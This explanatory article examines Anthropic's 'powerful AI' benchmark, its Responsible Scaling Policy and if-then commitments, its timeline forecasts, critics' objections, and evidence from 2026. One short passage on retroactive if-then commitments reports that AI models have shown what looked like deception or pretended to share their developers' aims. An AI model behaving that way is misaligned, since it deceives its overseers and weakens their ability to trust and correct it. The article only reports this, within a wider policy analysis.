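# Anthropic's "powerful AI" benchmark and its role in the company's policy proposals and safety planning

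## Background: a company that plans for a general level of AI and for specific dangers

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most fields, works on its own for long periods and can use any digital interface a person can. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the term in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), instead attaches safeguards to particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and none of its levels corresponds to powerful AI.

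### The company

Anthropic trains large AI models and sells access to them. It calls itself "an AI safety and research company" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Dario Amodei founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and other former colleagues from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes starting out as a biologist, moving to AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medicine, and soon concluding that it would also bring serious risks.

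Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that loosens directors' usual duty to stockholders. Delaware's version lets the board pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company materially affects and a public purpose written into the company's charter (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic has reworded its public purpose once. In the 2021 incorporation papers, the aim was to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replace with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

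A public benefit charter gives directors room to refuse a high takeover offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as a contrasting example in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above Twitter's estimated worth that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Experts also told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. For that reason the company added a trust, which it describes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its five members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a share of the company's board that grows over time to a majority.

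Outside shareholders have put little pressure on either device, because the company's shares did not trade publicly until recently. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The company expects to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company, and The Irish Times expected it to ask investors for patience (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

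### Developer and advocate

Anthropic builds the technology it warns about and asks governments to regulate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls this a middle way. He argues that refusing to build AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He also argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

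Amodei supports some regulation because a company's pledge binds only that company. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he treats voluntary measures as an easy choice and government rules as necessary "to some extent". He wants those rules to be as simple and light as the job allows, because they can destroy economic value or backfire, and they coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also worries about how slowly political institutions move, comparing them to Treebeard, the Tolkien creature who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

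Critics have accused the company of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges both charges. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf objects that an industry in that position should not police itself, and this objection holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

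Anthropic's forecast that AI will soon outdo Nobel laureates is both a warning to governments and a sales pitch to investors. This double role doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a good reason to want a version precise enough for outsiders to check.

### A general level and a single danger

Parents plan for a child's general maturity and for specific dangers. They expect her to be grown up at about eighteen, able to earn a living and run a household, and they save money with that in mind. They also lock the medicine cabinet the week she learns to climb onto the counter.

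"Grown up" is a general level. It combines many abilities and has no clear boundary, and nothing in particular has to happen on the day a child reaches it. Climbing onto the counter is a single ability that is easy to notice. The parents know why it is dangerous and have already decided what to do about it.

A general capability benchmark describes how capable AI will be overall, and people use it as a planning target. In AI research, "benchmark" more often means a test with a score, but powerful AI is a benchmark only in the planning sense. A risk threshold names one dangerous ability and specifies what must happen if a model has it. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, then before offering it to customers, its developer must make sure they cannot get that guidance from it.

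A model might give dangerous help with pathogens while it still writes poor novels and fails at week-long projects, so a developer that waited for AI to reach a general level of ability before adding safeguards could be far too late. But thresholds for weapons-related abilities are little help to a government that wants to know how many power stations to approve or how many office jobs might disappear. It needs some idea of how good AI will be at most things, and by when.

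### If-then commitments

Developers usually write risk thresholds as if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form. A developer names a capability X and the protections Y that a model with X would need, and promises to hold back release or further development until Y is ready.

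The primer's worked example shows how much detail the form needs. The "tripwire" capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even keep the model.

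Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is harder than defining the tripwire. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Testers instead use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the ability is close.

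The commitment appeals largely because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards by then, and someone who thinks it will never come can expect to pay for little more than the tests. A general benchmark depends more on forecasts, since preparing for powerful AI in 2027 makes sense only if 2027 is roughly right. Forecasts still have a role in the commitment, because the primer also recommends that companies predict when a tripwire will arrive so that the safeguards are ready in time.

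The Carnegie Endowment's primer acknowledges that the science is young and that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. It also says that voluntary commitments should not be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and so argues that regulation should eventually take over. It suggests that early commitments include an escape clause in case a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

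*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people writing such commitments in 2020 might well have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. The example is hypothetical, since nobody made those promises in 2020, but it suggests that a danger can seem less like a reason to stop once it has arrived. A company that sets its own conditions for pausing is also free to change them.

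### Rival names for advanced AI

The field has many names for a general level of AI, and the most common is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a definition from a 1997 paper on international security: systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023, running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Other definitions set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent.

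Two other terms are not defined by comparison with an ordinary human worker. "Superintelligence" roughly means AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, whatever its specific abilities.

These differences mattered less when every version of AGI was far off. Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but not from inside. AI has improved unevenly, so current systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

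The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces the revival of the term "AGI" in the 2010s to companies like OpenAI, which went on to use it in their marketing. Amodei makes a similar complaint in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered science-fiction baggage and hype. He offers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. Windows Central reports that he called AGI a "marketing term" in a CNBC interview.

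The AI Now Institute thinks the new name doesn't escape the problem, and counts Amodei's image of "geniuses in a datacenter" among the industry's grand rhetoric. Anthropic also hasn't settled on one term. It described its mission as a safe transition through "transformative AI" when it announced a new trustee, and Ortutay found the same phrase in its filings for the share sale. On its own, "powerful AI" is, if anything, vaguer than "AGI", but Amodei added a list of properties that a reader can compare with real systems one at a time. Toner would go further and have people name the exact milestone they think will change things and say why. One of her suggestions, the full automation of AI research, is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

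### Requests for information

Anthropic presented its benchmark to the US government in a reply to a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks the public for facts and opinions before it settles a policy. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on 6 February 2025, on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks earlier. Anyone could submit one reply of up to 15 pages by 15 March.

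The administration had already decided that the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. A company that wanted safety measures therefore had good reason to present them as a way to strengthen the country.

A reply of this kind has almost no formal force. The National Science Foundation promised only that the government would take comments "into consideration", ruled out treating them as offers that could become a contract, and required respondents to let the government reuse their text without credit. A company takes on no obligation by replying and faces no penalty if its forecast turns out wrong, but it puts its position on the public record, where others can hold it to what it wrote. Anthropic's recommendations covered six areas, from testing AI models for national security risks to expanding the power supply, and the company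 presented all of them as preparation for powerful AI.

### Main dates

- 19 September 2023: the first version of the RSP takes effect, according to the public log of changes that Anthropic keeps for the policy.
- October 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*. The second version of the RSP takes effect on the 15th of the same month.
- 6 March 2025: Anthropic sends its submission to OSTP.
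- 24 February 2026: a complete rewrite of the RSP takes effect. Anthropic now also publishes safety goals and reports on the risks of its models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls on AI companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Leaders of other large AI companies add their voices within two days, as Gibson reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

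## What "powerful AI" means, property by property

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so Amodei had to define what counts as its arrival. He assumed a model much like the language models of 2024, or perhaps several of them working together, and listed what it could do. Anthropic (2025) gave the US government a shorter list with different wording in its March 2025 letter to OSTP. In January 2026, Amodei repeated his original list almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

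### The essays and the letter compared

| Property | Essays of October 2024 and January 2026 | Letter to OSTP, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | "Matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering |
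| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with more skill than the most capable humans | The same interfaces, with no level of skill given |
| Autonomy | Carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary | Reasons through complex tasks over similar periods, like a highly capable employee |
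| Physical tools | Has no body, but controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
| Copies | Millions at once, working separately or together | Not listed |
| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Not listed |

The biggest change is in the level of skill required. Amodei's essays require AI that reasons better than a Nobel laureate and also beats the best people in the world at anything a person can do through a computer. Anthropic's letter requires only that it equal the laureate, and sets no standard for the computer work. A system that reasons as well as a laureate but handles a spreadsheet like an average clerk could count as powerful AI under the letter, but it would meet neither of the essays' requirements.

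Some of the other edits make the definition harder to meet. "Most disciplines" is broader than "most relevant fields" because it could include law or history. But Anthropic also removed writing from the named fields, along with Amodei's examples of what the intelligence could achieve: proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult codebases from scratch.

Of Amodei's five fields, only biology and writing have corresponding Nobel Prizes (physiology or medicine, and literature). Anthropic dropped writing, so biology is the only field on its list with laureates. Mathematics, engineering and computer science have no Nobel Prize, so in those fields "Nobel Prize winner" can only mean something like "one of the best people alive".

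The letter refers readers to Amodei's essay for more detail, so Anthropic was probably abridging for a White House office, to which novel-writing matters little, rather than deliberately lowering the bar. Still, a forecast that AI will equal laureates is easier to fulfil than one that it will surpass them, and anyone checking Anthropic's prediction has to choose which version to test.

In January 2026 Amodei went back from the lower version to his original wording, including the millions of copies and the 10-to-100-fold speed. He now used it to describe the level of AI at which he starts to worry about civilization, whereas in 2024 it had been the starting point for a hopeful account of medicine and economic growth.

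### Copies, speed and the size of the country

Amodei sums up his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", where "country" refers to the number of copies running at once. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same machines to run many copies. Amodei expected the clusters of about 2027 to be large enough to run millions.

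He based the speed figure on AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to slow these systems down and better chips to speed them up, but so far the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

The letter to OSTP doesn't list copies or speed among its four properties. It only implies them through the image of a country of geniuses, which Anthropic offers as a "useful conceptual framework". A single system could have all four properties, but a government has good reason to care how many there are, because millions of artificial Nobel laureates would put pressure on the job market and the power grid in a way that one would not.

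Descriptions of the inhabitants have varied too. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic compared future AI to a new state "populated by highly intelligent people". By January 2026, Amodei was asking readers to picture 50 million people far more capable than any Nobel laureate.

A simple sum gives a sense of the scale. It is only an illustration, with figures from the low end of Amodei's ranges. Suppose a company runs one million copies at 10 times human speed, day and night. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works 40 of them. The copies then do the work of

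1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000,000

full-time workers. At 100 times human speed the answer is 420 million.

The lower figure, 42 million, is close to Amodei's 50 million, but this is probably a coincidence. Amodei was setting up a thought experiment, not forecasting the size of a cluster, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported his number under a headline about every AI cluster having the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. The number also seems to be a headcount before any allowance for speed, because Amodei added that the imagined country would take ten mental steps for every one of ours. Fifty million copies working ten times as fast and around the clock would do the work of 2.1 billion people.

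All of these totals assume that work consists entirely of thinking. Amodei warns that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software. For example, a chemist might spend half of a 40-hour week reasoning and the other half waiting for reactions to finish. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the reasoning from 20 hours to 2 but still wait 20 hours for the reactions, so the week's work would take 22 hours, a speedup of less than twofold. Thinking a hundred times as fast would save only another 1.8 hours. More copies would help if each had its own reactions to run, but that would require more laboratories.

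The sum also counts a million copies as a million separate minds. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a second copy checking the first is less useful than a second scientist would be. Amodei suggests that developers could fine-tune groups of copies for particular tasks, which would give the country specialists but might do little about mistakes that all the copies share.

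### Which properties a tester could check

Speed is the easiest property to check but the least useful for identifying powerful AI, because by Amodei's account AI already had it in 2024. The number of copies a company can run depends as much on its stock of chips as on the model. An outsider could estimate that number from the size of the cluster and the computing power each copy needs.

In the letter's version, the ability to use interfaces and physical tools is also fairly easy to test. A tester can give the system a desktop computer or connect it to a laboratory robot and see whether it can use it. Amodei's version is much harder to meet because the system would have to outdo the world's best people at every kind of remote work, from making videos to directing experiments. Nobody has a list of those tasks or of the people who do them best.

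Autonomy is testable in principle, since a tester can set tasks that are known to take people a certain time. But neither Amodei nor Anthropic specifies whether the hours, days and weeks are the AI's or a person's. At ten times human speed, an AI would finish a person's 40-hour task in 4 hours. If it worked unattended for a full week of its own time, it would do 42 weeks of human work. A tester would also need to know how often the system has to succeed. "Highly capable employee" doesn't specify whether that means finishing half of all week-long projects, nearly all of them, or something in between.

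Intelligence is the central property and the hardest to test. Judging whether a system qualifies in "most disciplines" requires a list of disciplines to count. If a system beats the best people in mathematics and computer science but lags behind them in biology and engineering, it passes in only half of the fields Anthropic names, not most. If physics and economics are added to the list, the result depends on how the system does in those two fields.

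It is also unclear what equalling a Nobel laureate involves. Laureates win for particular discoveries, often the work of many years, so a tester can't expect a machine to make one during a short test. Exams are practical, but many people who do well in them will never win a Nobel Prize.

Proving unsolved theorems is the best test among Amodei's examples, because the answer isn't known in advance and a computer can check the proof. In September 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were resolving major open questions on their own. But mathematics is only one field, and most of the others have nothing like a proof checker. A testable definition would name the fields, the tasks and the share of those tasks on which AI has to outperform humans.

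### Wolf's objection: good answers and no new questions

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, doubts that the kind of AI companies are building would bring the discoveries Amodei expects. At school, Wolf could tell where a teacher was heading and what the examiners would ask. But as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book or to question what he had learned. He thinks people misunderstand genius when they picture Einstein as a scaled-up top student.

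Wolf thinks a scientific revolution begins when someone suspects that everybody else is wrong, as Copernicus did when he proposed, against all the knowledge of his day, that the earth goes round the sun. Language models learn from what people have already written, and companies train them to be obliging assistants. The hardest tests of the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consisted of difficult questions with known answers, the kind Wolf had excelled at. If those trends continued, he expected "a country of yes-men on servers". A few months later he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that finding the answer in science is often easy once someone has asked the right question.

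Amodei and Wolf draw opposite conclusions from the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool derived from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit other genes. Amodei attributes the delay to a shortage of talent and argues that more or better researchers would have made the discovery sooner. Wolf takes it as evidence that knowing the facts is not enough, since someone had to ask whether a system known for one purpose might serve a very different one.

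The disagreement is about whether asking that sort of question is part of intelligence or a separate gift. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, along with reasoning, learning and planning. By that definition, a country of yes-men would not be powerful AI, so Wolf's real disagreement is with the forecast that current methods will lead to powerful AI. The letter to OSTP is more open to Wolf's objection because it refers only to "intellectual capabilities", which a tester could easily attribute to a system that is merely brilliant at exams.

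Mathematics has since provided some evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Pagel (2026) describes the proof as the latest in a year of AI solutions to the hardest open problems, in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* These results make it difficult to maintain Wolf's 2025 view that language models mostly fill in gaps between things people already know.

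Wolf had already allowed for this kind of result. He wrote beforehand that he expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but that this would not be a paradigm shift. For him, a paradigm shift would mean connecting fields that nobody had connected and so opening up a new area of research. He thought the equivalent in the board game Go would be inventing the game rather than playing it brilliantly. Claude, by contrast, helped to answer a question that Bernhard Riemann had already asked.

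In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives a reason to take the distinction seriously. He quotes his colleague Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, and that theorems by themselves are not the point. Bessis writes that one of his best theorems is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. The creative work behind the paper, which he never submitted to a journal, still drained him, and counting proofs would miss most of that effort.

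Wolf proposed testing whether a model that has not seen a recent discovery starts asking the right questions. He admits that this is hard to arrange, because developers train most models on nearly everything people have written. Until someone manages it, his objection remains unresolved for scientific revolutions. It is much weaker against the expectation that AI will disrupt office work or national security, where plenty of useful work and harm require no new questions.

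### What would hold back a country of geniuses

Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He borrows the economists' notion of marginal returns, which is the benefit from adding one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He therefore rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data and society limit progress.

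He names five possible constraints. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.

Some systems are also too complex to predict, however clever the forecaster, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Other constraints are human, such as laws, habits and misplaced fears, which Amodei blames for holding back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last constraint is the laws of physics.

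He expects intelligence to get around most of these limits eventually, but not the laws of physics. AI might help build a bigger accelerator, or replace some animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish. In biology, he argues that a small number of discoveries, mainly new tools and techniques, drive most of the progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. That forecast is radical by ordinary standards but modest for a workforce of tens of millions working around the clock, because he takes the limits seriously.

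People who expect faster change complain instead that Amodei treats powerful AI as a plateau. Nothing in his list implies that AI would stop improving a little above the level of a Nobel laureate. He replies in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might expect because the other limits will remain. His reply holds only if much greater intelligence would not find quick ways around those limits. If it did, the world would pass through the powerful AI stage quickly, and that stage would be a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

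Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, focuses on the human constraints. In Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (January 2025), he finds Amodei's account of scientific progress plausible but thinks it says little about the institutions involved. His main example is a drug made for a single patient. The US drug regulator relies on clinical trials, which cannot test a treatment that only one person will take. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system. Ball agrees that AI will have creative ideas for reform, but people have had such ideas for decades, and he thinks political will has been lacking. Similarly, he argues that even with better military strategy, the Pentagon would still have to buy and build new weapons through its own bureaucracy.

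This objection does not affect the definition, since Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do, not by what people let it do. It is a bigger problem for anyone who plans around the date. Even if AI reaches the level of a Nobel laureate in 2027, hospitals and armies need not change that year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that many effects on society may come a few years after the technology itself.

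Institutions can be a bottleneck even in mathematics, which needs no laboratories or regulatory approval. Litt fears that universities and journals, as now designed, could cause human understanding of the subject to stall while AI becomes superhuman at it. He thinks mathematicians will avoid this, but only by changing how the profession works.

Ball also points out that bad rules would delay or forbid many law-abiding uses of AI, while criminals would ignore the rules. A country of geniuses could therefore be quick to help someone who wants to cause harm, even if the rules slowed its work on curing diseases.

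## The expected date, and how far AI of late 2026 fits the definition

Anthropic and its chief executive gave a date for powerful AI at least six times between October 2024 and June 2026. Some statements give the earliest year it might arrive, and others give the period when the company expects it. People often quote them as if they were one forecast.

### Six statements of the date

| When | Where | Wording |
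|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", or might take much longer |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, statement on the Paris summit | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, letter to OSTP | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary of the letter | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
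| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer" |

The web summary makes a stronger claim than the letter it summarizes. The letter, sent to the White House office, says that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, while the summary says that Anthropic expects it and ends the period in early 2027. The summary also attributes this expectation to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which only calls 2026 a possibility. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out this mismatch in a footnote to Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The summary's wording may simply be the result of shortening, but it is easier to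 quote and test than the letter's.

Anthropic's letter to OSTP includes one unhedged prediction about timing, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A month earlier, in its statement on the Paris summit, the company had been almost certain only that powerful AI would arrive by 2030.

Journalists also dropped qualifiers. The headline of AINews' *Anthropic CEO* changed "possibly by 2026 or 2027" to a forecast that AI will match a country of geniuses by 2026.

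In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. The same essay contains some of his boldest statements about timing, several of which appear in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that AI might be more capable than everyone within one to two years, and that if progress continued at its exponential rate, it could not "possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than people at essentially everything.

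The earliest expected date has also slipped by at least a year since October 2024, when "as early as 2026" meant a little over a year away. In January 2026 Amodei repeated that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which by then meant 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 "a year or two longer" meant mid-2027 to mid-2028. Yet Amodei has grown more confident, and now calls powerful AI likely in that period, provided that the scaling laws hold.

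### An earliest date and an expected date

A family might reasonably start packing if their builder says he expects their new house to be ready by March, but if he says only that it could be ready by then, he is not telling them to give up their flat that month.

AI forecasts work the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 25 percent by the middle of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2029 and 90 percent by 2036. She can truthfully say that it could come as early as 2026, but her central expectation, the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029. Someone who reports that she expects powerful AI in 2026 gives a date three years too early.

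An early date is still useful, because a company that needs two years to develop a safeguard has to start two years before the danger could arrive. Engineers who build flood defences likewise plan for the worst year in a century rather than for average rainfall, but they also state how likely that year is. Anthropic attached no probability to its date, so an official reading the letter couldn't tell whether to take modest precautions against a one-in-ten chance or reorganize a department around a one-in-two chance.

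Greenblatt tried to estimate the missing probability. "We expect" sounds to him like more than 50 percent, whereas "could" sounds like about 25 percent. He reads the sentence about the current administration as perhaps 80 percent by January 2029, which still leaves the probability for early 2027 quite uncertain.

The web summary is more useful than a statement that powerful AI could come by the end of 2027, because the summary makes a claim that can turn out wrong, while the weaker statement couldn't be faulted even if 2027 ended without powerful AI. But the summary is probably a less faithful account of what Amodei believed.

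Amodei bases the early date on scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI systems as researchers add computing power and training tasks. In January 2026 he wrote that systems had been getting predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill, and in June he cited over a decade of evidence for this. That is a good reason to expect further improvement, but predicting a date also requires judging which point on the curve corresponds to a Nobel laureate who can work alone for weeks. People who accept the same curve can disagree about that by many years. Amodei wrote that the timing deserved its own essay.

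### Greenblatt's milestones

In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to make the forecast checkable before its date. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for this level of AI, and he gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. He wished the prediction were more precise and included intermediate predictions for 2026. He also cautioned that it was not a consensus among Anthropic's staff. The only people there he knew to expect powerful AI so soon were Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder, though many others expected it just somewhat later.

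Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI could carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It could also do nearly all the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do from home. He didn't require it to do all of this at once, since there might not be enough chips, but he expected enough copies to take over something like a quarter or more of America's remote white-collar work, if companies used them for that and the law allowed it.

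He would count the prediction as false if AI was obviously incapable of all these things at the start of July 2027. He thought the automation of AI research was the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Office work and science could take longer, because an AI needs time to learn the details of each job.

He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent. Since Anthropic had given no figure, he assumed that it meant about 50 percent. A simple calculation shows why he wanted earlier tests. Imagine an observer who at first finds the two forecasts equally credible. If powerful AI doesn't arrive on time, the observer should still give Anthropic's forecast about a 35 percent chance of having been the better one:

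0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.94) ≈ 0.35

A forecast of 50 percent is wrong half the time even when the forecaster is well calibrated, so one miss proves little. If powerful AI does arrive, the observer should move to about 89 percent, because Greenblatt had thought it so unlikely:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.06) ≈ 0.89

To find out what should happen on the way, he borrowed the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027 in that story. Greenblatt thought that the real world of October 2025 was about four months behind it, which puts it at the story's June 2025, with 27 months still to go. Anthropic's date left about 17. He therefore squeezed the remaining events into around 60 percent of the time and arrived at this schedule for AI inside a leading company:

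| Date | What AI can do | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Completes about half of the tasks that take an engineer an hour and a half | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Completes most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Completes most tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
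| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering | No figure needed |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research and development | No figure needed |
| March 2027 | Counts as powerful AI | No figure needed |

Greenblatt didn't believe this schedule. He expected December 2026 to look like the schedule's March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI managing tasks of nearly a day. His main reason was a trend measured by the evaluator METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, models would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, or only 3 hours at an 80% success rate. He guessed that real tasks inside an AI company are harder for AI than METR's, so he halved the 16 hours to 8, about one working day, whereas the schedule required AI to handle tasks that take months.

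He also expected the last few skills to be a problem. An AI that can do almost all of an engineer's work can still delay a project if it fails at the rest. Engineering is also only part of AI research, so he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent.

A less technical argument gave Greenblatt the most pause. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely carry out software projects by itself, and now it was fairly good at them, so perhaps it could make the remaining progress in another eighteen months. He agreed that METR's trend was too new to rely on heavily. But he thought that even if AI had taken over all engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive by early 2027.

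### The milestones and the record of 2026

In March 2025 Amodei made one short-range forecast that outsiders could check. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged in November that the 90 percent forecast had not come true. Anthropic published its own figures the following June in *When AI Builds Itself*, an article by Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its in-house research institute. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. Amodei was right about the direction, but Anthropic itself was apparently still below 90 percent eight months after the end of his three-to-six-month range.

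Greenblatt had already warned that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure. When he wrote, AI was probably producing most of Anthropic's code, but staff thought it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

The article also reports that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an internal survey, staff estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, they produced about four times as much as they would with no AI tools.

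Four is higher than even the aggressive schedule's figure for June, and more than twice what Greenblatt expected by December. But the numbers measure different things. He would count a speed-up of 4 only if AI were worth as much to the company as having every engineer work four times as fast, including in meetings. Someone who produces four times as much with AI may be making some things that nobody would have bothered to make before, and people are not very good at guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. The survey suggests that progress was faster than Greenblatt expected, though it can't show by how much.

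Revenue supports the same reading. Greenblatt expected AI companies to be earning around $100 billion a year by May 2027. Anthropic alone was on track for an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of June 2026, up from $9 billion six months earlier.

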